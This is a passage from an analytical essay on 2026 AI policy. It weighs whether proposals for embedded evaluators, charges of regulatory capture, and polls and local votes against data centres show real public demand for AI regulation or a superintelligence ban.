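One provision is specific enough to trace. It would have outside evaluators work inside an AI company all the time, with about as much access as its employees, whereas an ordinary auditor visits a company, checks its records and leaves.

| Document, 2026 | Who would check | Based inside the company? | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bores and colleagues, 3 September | Third parties | Not specified | No, the companies would agree to it |
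| Amodei, mid-September | Third parties such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models | Yes | Voluntary at Anthropic, but he wanted governments to require it elsewhere |
| ARI and other groups, 16 September | Independent evaluators and auditors | Not specified | Yes |
| White House accord, 29 September | Outside auditors, company staff and boards | "Similar steps", according to Amodei | No |
| Amodei, November | Embedded evaluators | Yes | Yes |
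| SAFE AI Act draft, December | Government evaluators | Yes | Yes |

Amodei's September essay is the earliest of these documents to propose placing evaluators inside AI companies. Earlier bills relied on audits, such as the yearly outside audits that the final version of California's SB 1047 would have required from 2026. The SAFE AI Act draft came nearly three months after the essay, so its sponsors could have taken the idea from him.

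The bill's sponsors could have borrowed the idea of closely supervising a dangerous industry from banking or nuclear regulation instead of from Amodei. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei himself cited, sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff, and American nuclear regulators have stationed inspectors at power plants since the 1970s. The bill's similarity to Amodei's plan would be stronger evidence of his influence if the bill repeated something peculiar to the plan, such as his phrase "employee-like access". A draft of the provision from before 12 September would rule him out as its source, unless he had discussed it privately with the sponsors.

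The draft also differs from Amodei's plan in who employs the evaluators. A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can choose them, and an evaluator that publishes an embarrassing report may worry about losing access. Government evaluators would not need the company's invitation. Even if the sponsors got the idea from Amodei, they changed the part that matters most to anyone worried about capture.

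### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics mean two nearly opposite things when they accuse AI executives of seeking regulatory capture. Some fear heavy rules that only large companies can afford to follow. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic in an October 2025 post on X of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed the company for a wave of state AI bills that he said was harming start-ups. He also called Amodei's November 2026 plan regulatory capture. Other critics fear light rules that leave the companies in charge. Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

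Sacks's claim about the states does not fit California's record well. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and Anthropic asked him to weaken it before giving it qualified support. Anthropic had more influence on SB 53, which took the idea of a revenue threshold from the company's proposal. But that threshold exempts small developers from the law's main duties, which counts against the idea that Anthropic wanted to burden start-ups. Trahan's federal bill predates both of Amodei's essays on pacing.

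The other version has more support. In October, about a month after Amodei publicly called for a slowdown, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes the draft as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it arguably made it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it already was. A draft bill is better evidence of what a company wants than an essay or its lobbying expenditure, which rarely reveals what the lobbyists asked for. The draft was widely criticized, and Amodei's outline came soon after, in November. If the outline was stronger because of that criticism, outside debate changed an executive's position.

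The accord also fits this second charge, because it left the companies to police themselves. But the vice president described working with companies as the administration's own preference, so the companies may not have had to persuade anyone.

One reply to both charges is that independent scientists gave the same warning long before the executives did, and the dates support this. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of AI that rapidly improves itself to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. Amodei's first reason for slowing down was this same idea. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, a year before OpenAI existed and seven years before Anthropic did. One member of Swoboda's team works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March 2023 pause letter, but readers can check the publication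 dates themselves.

So AI executives did not invent the warning to protect their companies, though they could still be using it for that purpose. Their agreement with the scientists is also weaker evidence for the warning than it seems, because the executives had read the scientists' work. Altman recommended Bostrom's book in the same 2015 blog post that Blumenthal later quoted, so a legislator who hears the warning from both Bostrom and Altman has not heard two independent conclusions.

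Swoboda and colleagues also examine the claim that talk of extinction lets executives dominate AI policy while they argue for self-regulation. They accept that executives are prominent, but point out that academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the 2023 statement. This doesn't settle who benefited from the coverage. Executives can still get most of the publicity when many professors sign, as the headlines of 30 May show.

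Defenders also point out that the executives oppose many AI bills. Altman threatened to leave Europe over the AI Act within days of asking the Senate for regulation. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to treat its general-purpose systems more leniently. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous", although he had proposed licences two years earlier. This record counts against Sacks's theory, because a company that wanted heavy rules to keep out competitors would have kept asking for licences. It does not rebut Karpf, because a company that hoped to write its own rules would still oppose rules written by others.

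Finally, an admission against one's own interest can be good evidence, because people seldom say damaging things about themselves unless they believe them. But it is disputed how damaging the warnings were. Saying that a product is powerful enough to be dangerous can attract investors as well as frighten them. Amodei wrote that developers could slow down together without losing their "commercial advantage" or America's lead, so by his own account he was not proposing a sacrifice. He made a more damaging admission in the same essay, that Anthropic's models had caused incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe. Customers and regulators could hold that against the company. Even so, such an admission is evidence of what Amodei believes, and he could be wrong about what it implies for more capable models.

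The timing of Amodei's change of mind fits both the charge and his defence. He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger. Anthropic was also behind OpenAI then, and by September 2026 it was ahead and preparing to go public. A leader has more to gain from a slowdown than a company trying to catch up. But the incidents also happened that summer, and Karpf reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the essay. They are rivals, so their approval would have helped preserve Anthropic's lead, unless they expected a slowdown to hold back someone else even more.

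Anthropic's response to the SAFE AI Act will be a better test than either essay, because the draft includes the evaluators Amodei asked for but takes away the company's power to choose them.

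## Polls and votes cited as public demand

Legislators cite polls and votes to show that citizens, and not only executives or experts, want a law. American polls find broad support for regulating AI no matter who pays for them, so the funders did not invent that support. Support for banning superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people in almost every field, depends heavily on which alternative the pollster offers. Votes against data centres, the large buildings that house AI companies' computers, are stronger evidence of public demand than polls, but not of demand for a ban on superintelligence.

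### How a poll can serve a campaign

A group that wants a law can commission a poll, publish it while legislators are considering the law, and then cite the result as public demand. The respondents may be sincere, but the group chose the subject, the question and the date, and it can withhold unfavorable results.

A sponsor gains little by repeating a poll and publishing only the most favourable result. If 60 percent of voters support a law and a group puts the same question to five samples of 1,000 people, the highest result will average about 62 percent. Rewording the question can raise the figure far more, as a survey by the AI Policy Institute shows. The institute has a stake in the subject. Its *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* describes the institute's mission as educating policymakers and the public about the urgent need for oversight of AI, and mentions a sister organisation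 that builds support for legislation. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute questioned 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June.

| What the voters could choose between | For the restriction | For the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing or disagreeing that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it | 82% | 8% |
| A ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
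| A ban on AI more powerful than today's, or compulsory safety standards | 21% | 66% |

A campaigner could truthfully report that four in five of these voters want companies to hold back, and an opponent that only one in five would choose a ban. The 82 percent is the least informative figure because people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey presents, and agreeing with this one did not require them to give anything up. The institute concluded that support for the ban "reads like a refusal of the unregulated alternative". The figures support that conclusion, though it also suits the institute, which campaigns for oversight.

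A poll taken after a senator announces a bill can't be the reason for the bill, although the senator may have expected the results. The people polled may also be repeating what they heard in the news.

Pollsters also tend to ask about AI on its own, which makes it hard to tell whether respondents would act on their answers. In a Fox News poll from May, 77 percent of voters called it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*), but a voter can call AI, prices and health care all urgent. Four days before the midterm elections, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a poll in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence, but people oppose many things that never affect their vote. To find out what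 voters would act on, a pollster has to make them choose between AI and other issues, as Gallup does when it asks for the country's most important problem.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In August 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and asked them to pause AI development. If they did not act, he warned in a passage that Common Dreams quoted, "my colleagues and I in the US Senate will". On 3 September, he and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

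*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, justified the bill by citing recent incidents and company leaders' admissions that AI was escaping their control. It cited no poll, so Sanders was appealing to expert warning rather than public demand.

Six days later Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, published a poll on the proposal. Common Dreams reported that 68 percent of more than 1,300 likely voters supported it and 25 percent opposed it. Support was 72 percent among Democrats and 63 percent among Republicans. Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on 23 September, according to the Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). They had announced the bill before the poll was published, so the poll can't have prompted it, but it could help them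 win support for it.

With more than 1,300 respondents, chance alone is unlikely to have moved the result by more than about three points. The sponsor and the wording matter more, and Common Dreams gave neither. Data for Progress may have run the poll for a group that wanted the bill to pass, or chosen the subject itself because the bill was in the news. Without knowing which, we can't fairly call the poll either part of the campaign or independent of it.

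The wording matters especially because voters could not have judged the bill itself. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted on the day of the announcement that the sponsors had not released the full text. Common Dreams described the banned systems as able to surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* uses a much broader definition, which includes any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", even if anyone could switch it off. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term people often define in much the same way. A voter could easily want to ban systems that resist shutdown without wanting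 to ban Astra.

If the pollster's question resembled Common Dreams' description, the 68 percent supported a narrower ban than the bill's. Support would probably also have been lower if the question had mentioned prison sentences. The high figure among Republicans may mean that the question did not name Sanders, since voters often adopt their party's position.

### What Sanders cited as public demand

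Sanders does not seem to have relied on this poll. On the day it came out, he posted about warnings from the people building AI, according to Common Dreams. When he cited polls himself, he used independent ones, usually for a different purpose. In his *Wall Street Journal* article *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, he argued for a halt to building data centres and quoted a Quinnipiac University poll in which 55 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good and 74 percent thought the government was doing too little to regulate it.

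On another occasion, Sanders urged Congress to act because an even larger share of Americans, 97 percent, wanted AI safety rules, according to Digital Today's *Sanders says 97 percent of Americans want AI regulation*. That group is too large to agree on any particular bill. Such figures also vary widely between surveys. Among those the article says Sanders cited, one found that 70 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, while Politico's found that 44 percent said it was developing too fast.

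His use of the election came closer to circular citation than his use of polls. When he introduced the bill in September, he told reporters that "candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). After the midterms, he cited AI's prominence in the campaign.

### Sponsored and independent polls

Advocacy groups' polls can be compared with those of universities and news organisations, which have no bill to promote. The largest sponsored poll here came from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) presents the results from 2,000 adults. In *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the institute called the public's preference for strong oversight "a clear mandate".

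The independent polls include an earlier Fox News poll, which Balara (2025) described in *Voters say go slow on AI development*. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed in September 2026. AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, followed with its own poll in October. Bull (2026) covered that poll in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

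| Poll | Who was behind it | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Advocacy group | Autumn 2025 | 64% want no superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or want none ever |
| Fox News | News organisation | December 2025 | About 80% prefer careful development to rapid development |
| AI Policy Institute | Advocacy group | June 2026 | 78% prefer compulsory standards to no regulation |
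| Quinnipiac | University | September 2026 | 86% support independent safety standards even if they slow AI down |
| AP-NORC | News and research organisations | October 2026 | 64% say AI is developing too fast |

These pollsters asked different questions, so it is a coincidence that two of them got 64 percent, but all five found large majorities for caution. Quinnipiac's figure for standards is higher than the AI Policy Institute's, although Quinnipiac reminded people that standards might slow development. It is therefore unlikely that advocacy groups produced the support for regulation with loaded questions. The Fox poll also came out nearly nine months before Sanders and Casar announced their bill, so the bill can't have created the support it found.

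Poll results differ on support for a pause or a ban. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 64 percent wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. When Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, 47 percent chose to slow down and 30 percent chose to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI, not stop it. This difference could arise without any dishonesty by the sponsors, since someone who would rather slow down may still support a pause when the only other choice is to reject it.

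A permanent ban probably has less support than a pause. The 64 percent in the Future of Life Institute's poll on superhuman AI combines people who would accept it once scientists agreed it was safe with people who would never accept it. The institute separated these groups when it asked about what it called expert-level AI. Forty percent wanted to wait for proof of safety, and 17 percent wanted it never to be built. More than 17 percent might want to rule out superhuman AI forever. But the Sanders–Casar bill would ban systems that merely match human performance, so the 17 percent may be the better guide to how many people want what the bill proposes.

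Agreement between pollsters does not show what first worried people, because every competent pollster would find the same fear if executives' warnings had frightened the whole country. Changes over time are more useful. In April 2025, Quinnipiac found that 44 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good, a figure the Future of Life Institute quotes. The share was 55 percent the following spring, in the poll Sanders cited, and 53 percent in September 2026, which Quinnipiac called little changed.

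Public opinion of AI became more negative before the Hugging Face incident, the employees' letter, Dario Amodei's September essay and the Sanders–Casar bill, and by this measure it did not worsen further after them. None of them can have caused the earlier change, though older warnings could have. Sanders's own campaigning could also have contributed, because it had begun by October 2025, when his office published a report warning that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). People's experience of AI at work or on their electricity bills could also explain the change.

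Fear for human survival may have risen even though the general view of AI did not worsen. In September, 73 percent of respondents told Quinnipiac they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own, the loss of control that Sanders and Casar stressed.

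Elites can also influence what pollsters ask about. Quinnipiac introduced its September results by referring to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", and CBS published its poll within a week of Amodei's essay. The warnings may not have affected the answers, but without them there might have been no poll on that subject for a senator to cite.

### Who moved first against data centres

On data centres, by contrast, local communities acted before national politicians did. *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, reports that towns and counties in states including Missouri, Indiana, Georgia and North Carolina had been passing temporary bans since August 2025. In December, more than 200 groups led by the environmental organisation Food and Water Watch asked congressional leaders for a national moratorium. Sanders endorsed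 one on 16 December and was probably the first member of Congress to do so, according to Davidson (2025) in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*.

These dates rule out Sanders as the origin of the first bans, but not local officials, or national campaign groups that may have helped residents organise. The best evidence that public opposition changed policy is that politicians reversed their positions. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* reports that most Democrats asked about a moratorium in late 2025 rejected it. Before the midterms, candidates of both parties were calling for pauses, including Mike Rogers, the Republican running for the Senate in Michigan, and Amy Acton, the Democrat running for governor of Ohio. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois had revoked tax breaks for data centres, and New York had passed a one-year moratorium on the largest data centres.

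Officials who had recently welcomed data centres would probably have continued to do so if voters had not objected. Rising electricity bills might have changed some officials' minds directly, but Axios describes the candidates' change of position as a response to voters. Much of this shift is discourse-led policy by the definition used here, and it is a clearer example than any of the federal AI bills.

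National politicians may still have added to the opposition once it existed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 49 percent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area in February and March, and 61 percent in June and July. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced their national moratorium bill in late March, between the two surveys. If they had driven the increase, opposition should have risen mostly among Democrats. Figures by party from the first survey would help test this. In the second, 69 percent of Democrats were opposed, as were 54 percent of Republicans, who are unlikely to have followed Sanders.

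Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez changed the reason for the demand. The campaign groups had complained about electricity bills and the climate. The first finding in the draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's office, is that "leading experts and industry leaders" had warned of catastrophic consequences from unchecked AI. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), also from his office, explains that the halt would last until there were strong safeguards, including rules to keep AI safe. Local protest came first, but the two legislators linked it to an argument from scientists and executives.

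*Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres in November 2026. These votes are better evidence of public demand than a poll because people had to turn out and the result had consequences. But campaigners tend to put measures on the ballot where they expect to win, so these results do not show that nearly every community in America would have voted the same way.

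### From data-centre votes to a superintelligence ban

On 2 December, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency and called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Gioino reported that his bill had not moved since the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee in September. In Giella's account, the 46 successful measures come immediately before Sanders's words "That is an unmistakable message" and his demand that Congress listen to the American people. That order could easily lead a reader to conclude that voters had endorsed the ban.

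The measures restricted whether and where companies could build data centres. A voter who dislikes the noise, the water use or the effect on electricity prices could support all of them and still want more powerful AI, as long as the data centres were built elsewhere.

The Annenberg surveys suggest that people's views on local data centres are largely separate from their views on AI. While opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points, the share who expected AI to affect the country badly went from 42 to 39 percent, a change that could be due to chance, and the share who wanted more regulation stayed at about two-thirds. Only 29 percent of people who had used AI many times in the past month or almost every day expected a bad effect, compared with 54 percent of those who had not used it. Yet 60 percent of the frequent users opposed a local data centre, almost as many as the 64 percent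 of non-users. If fear of AI were the main reason for the opposition, people who feared it less should have objected much less.

The AI Policy Institute's survey, however, is some evidence that the way companies use AI affects whether some voters will accept a data centre. Asked to choose between banning local data centres and allowing them with no rules for AI, 57 percent chose the ban. This fell to 38 percent when the alternative included AI safety rules and protection for workers. The institute put safety rules and job protection in the same answer, so we can't tell which of them mattered. People who would accept a data centre once the government had regulated AI were asking for regulation rather than a ban.

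Sanders may have been more careful than Giella's article suggests. Curi (2026), who saw his prepared remarks, reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders will declare AI a national emergency* that Sanders planned to cite the midterms as proof of discontent with AI and its effect on jobs and well-being, and then to argue separately that fears for human survival were also spreading. He went on to ask Congress to stand up to technology companies. If that was the "message", the data-centre votes are reasonable evidence for it.

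Sanders (2026) had stretched the evidence less in August, when he wrote in a letter to his constituents, in *Sen. Sanders seeks Vermonters’ views on AI, robotics technology*, that 75 percent of Americans supported the concept of his moratorium and that more than 500 cities, towns and counties had passed restrictions. The local restrictions are evidence of opposition to data centres, but not of support for a national halt until Congress makes AI safe.

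Other politicians treated the two demands differently. Before the midterms, Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates about Sanders's call for companies to stop building machines that humans cannot control. None of them endorsed it, though many other candidates by then supported pauses on data centres. If ambitious politicians follow the demand they perceive, they perceived much less demand for halting the technology than for pausing data centres. That may be changing. Curi reports that Abdul El-Sayed, newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, has supported proposals like Sanders's.

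### What legislative staff count as public opinion

Legislators depend on their staff to tell them what the public wants, and staff may not rely much on polls. The political scientist Susan Herbst interviewed staff in the Illinois legislature for *Reading Public Opinion* (1998). She found that they often treated news coverage and interest groups' views as public opinion, and tended to regard polls as too crude to help with the details of a bill. They had some reason to think so, since an interest group can explain what its members think of a particular clause, while most people who answer a poll have never heard of the bill.

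Herbst studied one state, before social media, and interviews are better evidence of how staff think than of why a bill changed. But if congressional staff work similarly, they could tell a senator that the public is alarmed just because newspapers covered an executive's warning, even if no voter had changed their mind. They could also miss real opposition, such as the steady public opposition to contra aid that the *New York Times* barely reported.

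Interest groups also choose which polls legislators see. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen collected results from several pollsters in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026), including an earlier Data for Progress finding that 46 percent of voters expected AI to hurt the economy. Demand Progress, another campaign group, used a similar collection to oppose a bill by Senator Ted Cruz, including Gallup's finding that 80 percent of Americans want the government to put AI safety first even if that slows development. Gallup had no stake in the bill, but Demand Progress did, and it chose which findings to present alongside Gallup's. A group that wanted fewer rules could use the AI Policy Institute's own survey to report that voters reject a ban by three to one.

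Asking constituents directly has the same problem. Sanders's August letter invited Vermonters to send him their thoughts and promised to publish the comments in a later newsletter. He welcomed all points of view, but the people most likely to reply were subscribers who had just read his case for slowing AI down.
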